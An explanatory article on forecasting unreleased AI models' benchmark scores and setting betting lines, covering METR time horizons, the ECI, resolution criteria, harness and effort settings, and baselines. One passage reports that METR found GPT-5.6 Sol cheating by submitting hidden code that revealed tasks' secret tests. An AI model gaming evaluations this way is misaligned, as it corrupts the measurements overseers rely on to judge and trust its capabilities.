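# Forecasting an unreleased AI model's benchmark score and setting the betting line

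## What is being forecast, and what a betting line is

Forecasting an unreleased AI model's benchmark score means estimating how well the model will do on a fixed set of test tasks (a benchmark) before anyone outside the company that built it has run the test. Suppose the company's current model solves 60% of the problems on a benchmark, and a forecaster expects its successor to solve 70%. She offers a bet at even odds on whether the score will be over or under 70%, and that threshold is the betting line. The current model's 60% is her baseline, the score from which she measures the expected improvement. A rival company's model or a trend fitted through many earlier models can also serve as a baseline.

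Her line of 70 comes from a predictive distribution, the probabilities she gives to every score the model might get. With even odds and no fee, the line belongs at the median of that distribution, the value with half the probability above it and half below. If she set it anywhere else, she would expect to lose money on bets on the likelier side. For example, if she gave the over a 60% chance and still accepted $10 bets on it at even odds, she would expect to lose $2 on each. The line doesn't show how sure she is, since someone who expects a score between 69 and 71 can post the same number as someone who expects anything from 40 to 95.

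### Why the median and not the average

In a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the median, the mean and the most likely value are the same, but forecasts of fast-growing quantities are seldom symmetric. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 about the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon of any model by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40.

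A lognormal curve (a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale) fits those three numbers closely. Its peak, the most likely value, is near 17 hours, and its mean is near 28 because a few very long outcomes pull the average up. For someone with these beliefs, only a line of 24 hours makes a fair even bet. The over wins about 72% of the time if the line is 17 hours, and about 39% if it is 28.

Prices on a prediction market can mislead in the same way. Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, ran a bucket market on a single model, in which traders bet on which of several non-overlapping ranges would contain the result. In a copy of the market, *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon*, from 9 May 2026, the range with the highest price was 9 to 10 hours, at 22%. But the median, found by adding up the prices from the lowest range, was just under 9 hours. The 9-to-10 range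 led partly because it was an hour wide, while the ranges just below it were half an hour each.

### One model, two models, or the frontier

The Sonnet market and the over/under in the opening example are both about one named model. People easily confuse this kind of forecast with a forecast of the frontier score, the best score by any model at a given date. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* covered the frontier score with a threshold ladder, a set of yes-or-no questions on the same score at rising thresholds. On 1 February 2026 traders priced "over 20 hours" at 53% and "over 21 hours" at 45%, so the market's line was between 20 and 21 hours, a few hours below Cotra's.

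The middle 80% of that distribution ran from about 11 to 44 hours, compared with about 6 to 12 hours for Sonnet 4.6 in May. The range was wider partly because the ladder had eleven months to run, but also because a frontier forecast has to cover models that nobody has announced, how many of them will come out in time, and whether METR will test them.

Cotra's own line was soon out of date. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by 5 March she thought 24 hours was far too low for December and guessed more than 100. METR published new results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If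 that means 40 hours, the result matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is well below her guess from March. The comparison is loose because METR had added much longer tasks to its tests in the meantime.

In a head-to-head, the bet is on which of two models scores higher. The forecaster needs to predict only the sign of the difference, so a surprise that moves both scores together, such as an unexpectedly hard set of tasks, matters less. When the gap is small, the outcome of a bet on "which model is better" can depend on the setting at which the models are run. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the commentator thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, still led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62.

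Release-date questions don't involve a score, but a score forecast often depends on the release date. On Polymarket, where people trade with real money, the market *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* let traders bet on when OpenAI would make version 6.1 or later of Astra available to the public. A copy from 5 September 2026 shows a 29% chance of release by the end of October and a 74% chance by the end of December, which implies a median date between the two. Traders had staked one dollar in total, so those prices are almost no evidence of what informed people believed.

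### Percentages, time horizons and the ECI

Most benchmarks report the percentage of problems solved, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. This limits how far the actual score can differ from a forecast near either end. If a model is expected to score 95%, its actual score can be at most 5 points higher but up to 95 points lower. The limits also mean that the same improvement in a model can look large on one test and modest on another. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, and 1% of FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5, in its medium setting in August 2025, solved 87% and 25%, gains of 80 and 24 points.

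METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring in units of human time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They first timed people with the relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Each model then attempts the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. One way to write that curve is

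p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls. At t = H the chance is exactly one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those values give a k of about 0.8, and the curve then implies about 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours, or that it works for two hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and that the tasks cover only software development. Both points are right and are reasons to check which version of the horizon a forecast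 uses, but people can still bet on the number.

Outside METR's tests, success rates also fall as tasks get longer, though less regularly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. Success also varied with the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

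Forecasters usually treat each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

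The measurements are rough, too. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228, GPT-5's horizon went from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. The result of a bet on whether GPT-5's horizon would exceed 180 minutes would therefore have depended on which version of the tests was used.

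For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates one capability score per model from its results on at least four benchmarks, using a formula that links capability to the expected percentage on each. The scale has no ceiling and its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch refits all the scores together whenever new results come in, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

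### What forecasters know, and when

Before a company announces a model, outsiders have the scores of earlier models, the trends through them and whatever they can infer about the company's plans. Cotra's January forecast belongs to this stage, as do most questions about the frontier score or a release date. People inside the company know far more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic with access to results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models. An outsider's trend line based on public scores is therefore already somewhat out of date.

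Once the developer publishes its own scores, usually at launch, forecasts are about the results it left out or the score an outside tester will get on the same benchmark. The published results are much better evidence than a trend, but they come from a company that benefits from high scores. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI showed results on nine benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and legal work, and thezvi remarked that the charts were, as always, somewhat selected to make the model look good.

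A model can then be on sale for weeks without an independent result on the benchmark in question. Meanwhile, users report their impressions, and other testers publish results on other benchmarks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its results, that it may publish nothing for some time after a release and may skip some models. Question writers allow for this delay. For example, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covered models released by 31 August but stayed open for two more months so that METR could measure them. In this last stage the forecaster can try the model herself, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the test will be run, what settings it will use and how noisy the result will be.

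Models do not always pass through the stages in order. For example, METR independently tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes.

### Who sets lines, and what for

Individual researchers such as Cotra set lines by publishing their medians. Other commentators attach a probability to a plain statement. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gives each prediction a confidence score, and the newsletter expects predictions at 90% to come true nine times out of ten. Survey organisers combine the answers of many experts. Trading sets the line on Manifold (play money) and Polymarket (real money).

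One reason to forecast a model's score is planning. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the trend is speeding up or tapering off, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps rising. Another reason is safety work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that AI developers already treat the automation of AI research as a capability to monitor and prepare for. Preparation takes time, so a warning is more useful before the model exists.

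Some forecasters mainly want to find out whether their picture of AI progress is right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, made dated predictions partly for this purpose. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the group behind it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to about 75%.

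GPT-5's release in August 2025 tested several such expectations. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, about 49% longer than the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's o3 and 25% longer than the 1 hour 50 minutes of xAI's Grok 4, the previous best. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5 fell far short of that, and he concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster.

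## Writing the question so that it can be settled

The forecasts for GPT-5 were easy to check because METR published a time horizon for the model around the day of its release, so everyone could use the same figure. Newer models have often had several scores on one benchmark, no score, or a score that changed within two weeks. A forecast question therefore needs resolution criteria, which are written rules that fix in advance which result counts.

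### Which model

People often forecast a model before they know its name. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes two sets of contracts on OpenAI's next release that Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events, ran in the summer of 2026. The contracts were about release dates, but a question about a score has the same naming problem. One set paid out if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" to the public before a given date. The other paid out on the release of Astra, a model OpenAI had disclosed under that name on 1 August. The Astra rules covered any model with that name, in any variant, and any release that OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed as the same underlying model, whatever its name.

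The Information reported in July that OpenAI was undecided about whether to call the model GPT-5.7 or GPT-6. If OpenAI had chosen GPT-5.7, the Astra contracts would have paid out but the GPT-6 contracts would not. On 2 September traders were almost certain that the model would be released before October, but they were unsure of its name. The GPT-6 contract for that deadline rose from under 20 cents to over 80 in about an hour and a half, with no new statement from OpenAI. OpenAI then launched the model as "GPT-6 Astra", which satisfied both naming rules. It released the model first to a limited group of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users, so the release date also depended on what counted as public.

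Under the rules of Manifold's market on Claude Sonnet 4.6, if Anthropic never released a 4.6, then 4.7 or 4.75 would count, but 5 would not. If Anthropic released a "Sonnet 4.5 (new)" instead, the market would resolve N/A and traders would get their stakes back. In Manifold's *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon*, "Mythos" meant any Claude model above Opus in Anthropic's range, even under a different name. Rules like these usually suit a score forecast better than an exact name does, because the forecaster is predicting how capable the company's next model will be and has no special insight into what the company will call it. The cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary, since a Sonnet 5 released in place of 4.6 might have been the model the traders had in mind.

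One version number can also cover several models. Manifold had a market titled *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?*, but METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding version, rather than the plain GPT-5.1. In November 2025 the market's creator decided to use METR's estimate for Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, and to count any model in the Gemini 3 series as Gemini 3. That was a sensible reading, but people who had already bet had not agreed to it.

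### Which version of the benchmark

A benchmark can also change after the question is written. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest part, from 50 problems to 43. If an answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so fixing the key can raise a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. A question written in 2025 about "the score on FrontierMath Tier 4" could be settled on either version.

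Small differences in reporting matter near the top of the scale. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score as 98%, while QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) put it at 97.6%. A bet on "at least 98%" would win on OpenAI's figure and lose on QbitAI's, so the question also needs a rounding rule.

METR's change of tasks in January 2026 had larger effects. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old set of tasks and 1.5 times on the new set, so a bet that it would be at least double would have won in December and lost in February.

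The GPT-5.1 market shows how this can spoil a comparison. In February, METR published a horizon for Gemini 3 Pro using the new tasks, which *Autonomy · Benchmarks · April 2026* (2026) lists as about 3.7 hours. That is well above the 2 hours 42 minutes that the market's creator had adopted for GPT-5.1, which came from the old tasks. If Codex-Max had gained as much from the change as GPT-5 did, its horizon would have been about 4.2 hours and GPT-5.1 would have won. A fair comparison was available, because METR added a new result for Codex-Max on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro's, according to its log. The market's rules should have required both horizons to come from the same version of the tests.

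Question writers have tried several clauses to cover future changes to the task set. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* accepts a new set of tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same task length. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* used the most comprehensive set METR reported, and its creator reserved the right to cancel the market if METR published only separate results for different subsets. Both clauses leave room for argument. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that were far longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and it is hard to say what "comparable difficulty" means for those. In an earlier informal poll, which a trader posted under Manifold's ladder for 2026, METR's staff gave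 on average only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer.

The safest rule is to name the version of the test and cancel the question if no score on that version appears. A question about a time horizon should also specify the type of task. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks.

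### Which harness and effort setting

In September 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The two scores came from different harnesses, which are the software, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

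| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a line of 80%, every score in the middle column is under and every score in the right-hand column is over. The effort setting changes the score a lot on the Standard harness but very little on the Provider Adapter. More effort doesn't always help. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, and its best result on the Provider Adapter came at the "high" setting. A question about the score at maximum effort can therefore have a different answer from one about the best score at any effort.

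Question writers had a warning about this in July, five weeks before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings OpenAI uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes companies' models comparable by giving them the same minimal interface, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way.

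Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice of harness depends on what the forecast is for. The Provider Adapter suits a forecast of what a customer can get from Astra, but measuring progress from an earlier model requires the same harness for both. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

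Changing the harness usually matters less than this. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on its old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, all within the wide margins of error.

### Whose measurement

Developers usually publish scores before independent testers do. OpenAI announced Astra's scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 at launch, whereas METR says that a time-horizon test typically takes at least one to two weeks, and its result for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, didn't come until February. A question that uses the developer's figure can therefore be settled at launch. But the developer also chooses the benchmarks, the harness and which score to headline. For ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI's launch announcement led with 99.9%.

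In 2025, traders on Manifold argued about whether to count the 32% that OpenAI reported on FrontierMath for its o3-mini model. OpenAI had used its own harness and allowed the model to run Python code. One trader pointed out that the figure was more than double Epoch AI's own score for the model and called the comparison meaningless. Another was about 95% sure that the 32% was a real result without statistical malpractice, and thought that a system with more computing power should count. An honest score can still be the wrong one to use if the question is about how the model performs under the conditions other models faced.

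Naming a source in the question helps only if that source publishes the number. An earlier market settled on OpenAI's 32%, even though its rules named the forecasting group AI Digest as the source and AI Digest had not clearly accepted the figure. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the trader defending the score conceded that the earlier market might have to be reopened.

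AI Digest's rules also excluded results that cost more than paying people to do the same work. Astra's best run on the Standard harness would probably not count under a rule like that. It cost $26,098, and ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, so the same money would buy about 2,000 human attempts.

The gap between developers' and outsiders' results seems to be systematic. *Autonomy · Benchmarks · April 2026* combined many benchmarks into a single ability score for each model and found that scores based on developers' own results differed from those based on third-party tests by about 6 to 11 points. For a forecast about capability, I would be tempted by neither speed nor convenience here:

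 an independent score is worth the wait, and a question about the developer's launch figures should stand separately, probably with a higher line.

Independent testers also have to make scoring choices. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. For example, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains on the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If the line were 24 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's standard rule and over it by the other two.

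METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its policy is to add a model to its results page only when it has an estimate it is confident in, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the page's latest update as of 6 October was from May. A question about the horizon "on METR's results page" would therefore have had no answer for Sol. The wording "as reported by METR" could have referred to 11.3 hours, or arguably to all three numbers.

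### By what date, and what if no number appears

A score question needs one deadline for the model's release and a later one for the measurement. Manifold's February and August markets both set them two months apart. That gap is reasonable, but the measurement may take longer. In August, METR still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The Sonnet 4.6 market had careful rules about names but didn't say how it would resolve if there was no result. It was due to close on 31 May, and METR's log up to August contains no Sonnet model after 4.5. The GPT-5.1 market would resolve N/A if METR seemed unlikely to test one of the models, and the creator would extend the deadline if a test still seemed likely. But it would resolve No if OpenAI never released a model called GPT-5.1, so people betting on Yes could lose because of a naming decision.

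The rule for a missing result changes what a price means. Suppose there is a 70% chance that METR tests a model in time and, if it does, a 60% chance that the result is over the line. If a missing result counts as No, the fair price of Yes is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the question resolves as N/A instead, the fair price is 60%. A reader who took the 42% as a judgement of the model's ability would underestimate the model. N/A is the better rule for a forecast of capability, and a separate question can cover whether the test will happen.

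### How one correction reverses three bets

On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results page with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's software had penalized steep success curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% success at too long a task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's by about 17%.

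| Bet on Opus 4.6's time horizon | At about 14.5 hours | At 11 hours 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 12 hours | Yes | No |
| Over 13 hours | Yes | No |
| Over 14 hours | Yes | No |

All three answers change, the first by a single minute, and rounding could change that first answer back. Metavert's table gives the corrected figure as about 12.0 hours, so a bet on "at least 12 hours" would win on the rounded figure but lose on the exact one.

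If a question settles early, this kind of correction can make the payout wrong. Under the rules of Manifold's 2026 ladder, the creator could settle a threshold as soon as a model passed it. If the creator had paid out "over 12 hours" and "over 14 hours" on 20 February, the best result would have been below both thresholds eleven days later. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May at 16 hours or more, so those payouts would have turned out right. A later model can make an early payout right only if the question is about the frontier, not about Opus 4.6 alone.

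Waiting 30 days after the first publication would have caught the March correction, but a week would have been too short. Wide ranges also help, as in the February market, where a single range from 8 to 16 hours contained both estimates. In its note on limitations, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, and with thresholds at 12, 13 and 14 hours, each is less than 10% above the one before.

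Waiting longer doesn't settle disagreements about method. METR calculated that Opus 4.6's horizon would be 7 hours 11 minutes based only on the tasks METR had kept private. It also found that the horizon would have dropped to 9 hours if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because better results on short tasks would have made the fitted curve steeper. Fithian has since recomputed the horizons of 26 systems with a different statistical model. The question should therefore name METR's published headline estimate, because "according to METR's data" could refer to any of these figures.

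### A model question

The following example uses a hypothetical Gemini 5 and an arbitrary line of 70%.

> Will Google's Gemini 5 score at least 70.0% on ARC-AGI-3? "Gemini 5" means the first Gemini model numbered 5 or higher that Google offers to all paying customers, or the flagship that replaces it under another name. If Google releases several versions together, the highest-scoring one counts. The result is the score on ARC Prize's leaderboard for the Semi-Private games in use when this question opens, with the Standard harness and the effort setting that scores highest. Google's own figures do not count, and neither do runs that ARC Prize rejects for cheating. The displayed score counts without further rounding. The question resolves on 31 August 2027 from the leaderboard as it stands that day, and later corrections do not change the answer. If Google has not released the model by 30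 June 2027, or the leaderboard shows no qualifying score on 31 August, the question resolves N/A. The question's author decides unclear cases and may not bet.

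## Choosing the baseline and extending the trend

The 70% line in that question was arbitrary. A forecaster can set a more justified line by adding the progress she expects to a baseline. The choice of baseline can matter as much as her view of how fast AI is improving. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people called it a disappointment, exactly what the trend predicted, or a large advance, depending on what they compared it with.

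### GPT-5 against four baselines

The table compares METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, with OpenAI's previous flagship, the frontier score, the last full generation and two versions of a fitted trend.

| Baseline | Time horizon | GPT-5 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's previous model | 1 h 32 min | 1.5 times as long |
| Grok 4, the frontier score | 1 h 50 min | 1.2 times as long |
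| GPT-4, the last full generation | about 5 min | 25 times as long |
| Trend from o3, doubling every 4 months | 2 h 55 min | 22% shorter |
| Trend from o3, doubling every 196 days | 2 h 17 min | the same |

The two trend rows were calculated afterwards, using the 113 days between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. The 196-day doubling time is METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, and the four-month doubling time describes the faster progress of 2024 and 2025.

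The figure for GPT-5's 25-fold gain over GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI, which also found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. Both gains fit the long-term trend. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, so a 25-fold gain means a doubling about every 189 days. People who remembered GPT-4 as a bigger leap were partly right, but they had also seen intermediate models achieve most of GPT-5's gain before it came out.

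A full generation is a poor baseline for setting a line, partly because few benchmarks stay useful that long. By the time GPT-5 came out, models already scored close to 100% on most of the tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score. Epoch AI therefore chose benchmarks that were popular in each period and hard for the older model, which tends to make both jumps look big. The 25-fold figure isn't stable either. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon grows 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

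The forecaster Wildeford argued in *GPT-5* that the model was on trend and could disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. His statistical model had predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so the actual horizon was somewhat lower than predicted but well inside the interval. GPT-5's gain on FrontierMath also matched the trend. It was less impressive on other tests. Grok 4 did at least as well on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on Epoch AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source Python projects.

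Wildeford thought the name GPT-5 had raised expectations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were each supposed to be a tenfold step in effective computing power, so people expected GPT-5 to be another. He doubted that OpenAI would have enough hardware for such a model before the end of 2025. He also suggested that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, an earlier model that introduced long reasoning before answering. That would have changed the baseline for the next numbered model without changing any model's capabilities. He considered GPT-5 a big improvement for the roughly 98% of ChatGPT users who didn't pay, because their baseline was the free model they had been using.

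SWE-bench Verified provides the strongest evidence that progress was disappointing. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would score 85% by the middle of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the starting score at 72% and the best score by the deadline at 74.5%, from Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the 13 they had expected. They found that progress on time horizons was in line with the main version of their model.

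*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judges the same forecast much more favorably. It describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% at the end of September, three points below the forecast and a month late, as "remarkably close". It also lists Opus 4.1 at 80%, not 74.5%, so the two reviews evidently count different ways of running the same model. Even without that discrepancy, a score close to 85% is weak evidence of a good forecast if the starting point was 72%. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures, a forecast of no progress would have missed by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5.

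Each of these readings of GPT-5 is right for the baseline it uses. But a fitted trend is usually the best starting point for setting a line on the next model, because it uses many models and accounts for how much time has passed.

 The developer's last model is then a useful check, since some companies are usually ahead of the trend and others behind it.

### Formulas for time horizons, the ECI and percentages

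For a time horizon, forecasters usually assume steady doubling:

horizon = baseline × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

With a baseline of 2 hours and a doubling time of four months, the forecast for six months later is 5.7 hours. METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

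The elapsed time has to run from announcement to announcement or from release to release. GPT-5 came almost eight months after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but less than four months after it released o3 in April 2025. With a four-month doubling time, the expected growth is 3.7-fold from the announcement and 1.9-fold from the release.

For the ECI, the usual rule is a straight line:

score = baseline + yearly gain × elapsed years

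Epoch AI found that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The linear rise in scores is consistent with time horizons doubling at a steady rate. If 5 points correspond to one doubling, as Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, close to METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023.

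Neither rule works for percentages over long periods, because both eventually pass 100. A logistic curve levels off instead:

score = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here c is the ceiling, m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. The curve is easy to extend by hand because the ratio of solved problems to solvable but unsolved ones grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length.

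Suppose the best score was 50% a year ago and is 70% now. A straight line gives 90% next year. Another method extends the trend in the ratio of points scored to points remaining below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, that ratio has gone from 50:50 to 70:30, which multiplies it by 2.33. Multiplying by 2.33 again gives a score of 84%. If a tenth of the problems have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores only 90%, and the same method gives 82%. With a ceiling of 80%, it gives 77%.

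Early scores are a bad guide to a benchmark's ceiling. METR notes that when fitting logistic curves to time horizons, small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings, and the same is true of percentage scores. Checking a sample of the problems for errors is a better way to estimate the ceiling, though a faulty problem doesn't always lower it, since some errors still let a correct solution pass.

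The ratio of solved to unsolved problems also helps in judging how far a forecast missed. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for the best year-end SWE-bench Verified score was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The best score when the forecasts were made was 55.0%, or 71.7% counting o3's announced result. From 55.0%, the forecasters expected a gain of 33 points and got 26. From 71.7%, they expected 16 and got 9, so the same 7-point miss is a much larger share of the expected gain. They expected the ratio to rise from 2.5 to 7.3, and it rose to 4.2. If the true ceiling had been 90%, a score of 88% would have meant solving 98% of the solvable problems.

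### Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt published a forecast in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* shortly before GPT-5's release. He had thought that progress might be very fast that year because companies were still spending relatively little on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, and OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to apply it to long programming tasks. By July he was less convinced, because Anthropic's new models were somewhat weaker than this theory implied and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at programming.

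He took o3's horizon as 1.5 hours and expected GPT-5 about four months after o3. With the four-month doubling time from 2024 and 2025, that meant one doubling, to 3 hours. He lowered this to a median of 2.75 hours because he expected the model to be slightly below trend, given early reports about GPT-5, weak results for Claude Opus 4 and the speed of the trend itself. He also suspected that METR's tasks gave misleadingly low results for models with long horizons.

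The first version of the post had a median of 3.5 hours because he had misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours. The doubling rule multiplies the baseline, so overstating it by half an hour added three quarters of an hour to the forecast. He corrected the error and also lowered his threshold for a jump far above trend from 8 hours to 6, which is two doublings from o3's horizon.

METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, 17% below Greenblatt's corrected line and 35% below his original one. A reply to the post pointed out that the horizon would have been 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, only four minutes under the corrected line. But that adjustment is fair only if o3's result is adjusted the same way. Greenblatt had warned that the difference between 2 and 3 hours was hard to measure, so the result is weak evidence that he was too optimistic.

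METR's revised tasks then raised both models' horizons:

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 ÷ o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast | 90 min | 165 min | 1.83 |
| METR's first estimates | 92 min | 137 min | 1.49 |
| METR's revised tasks | 121 min | 214 min | 1.77 |

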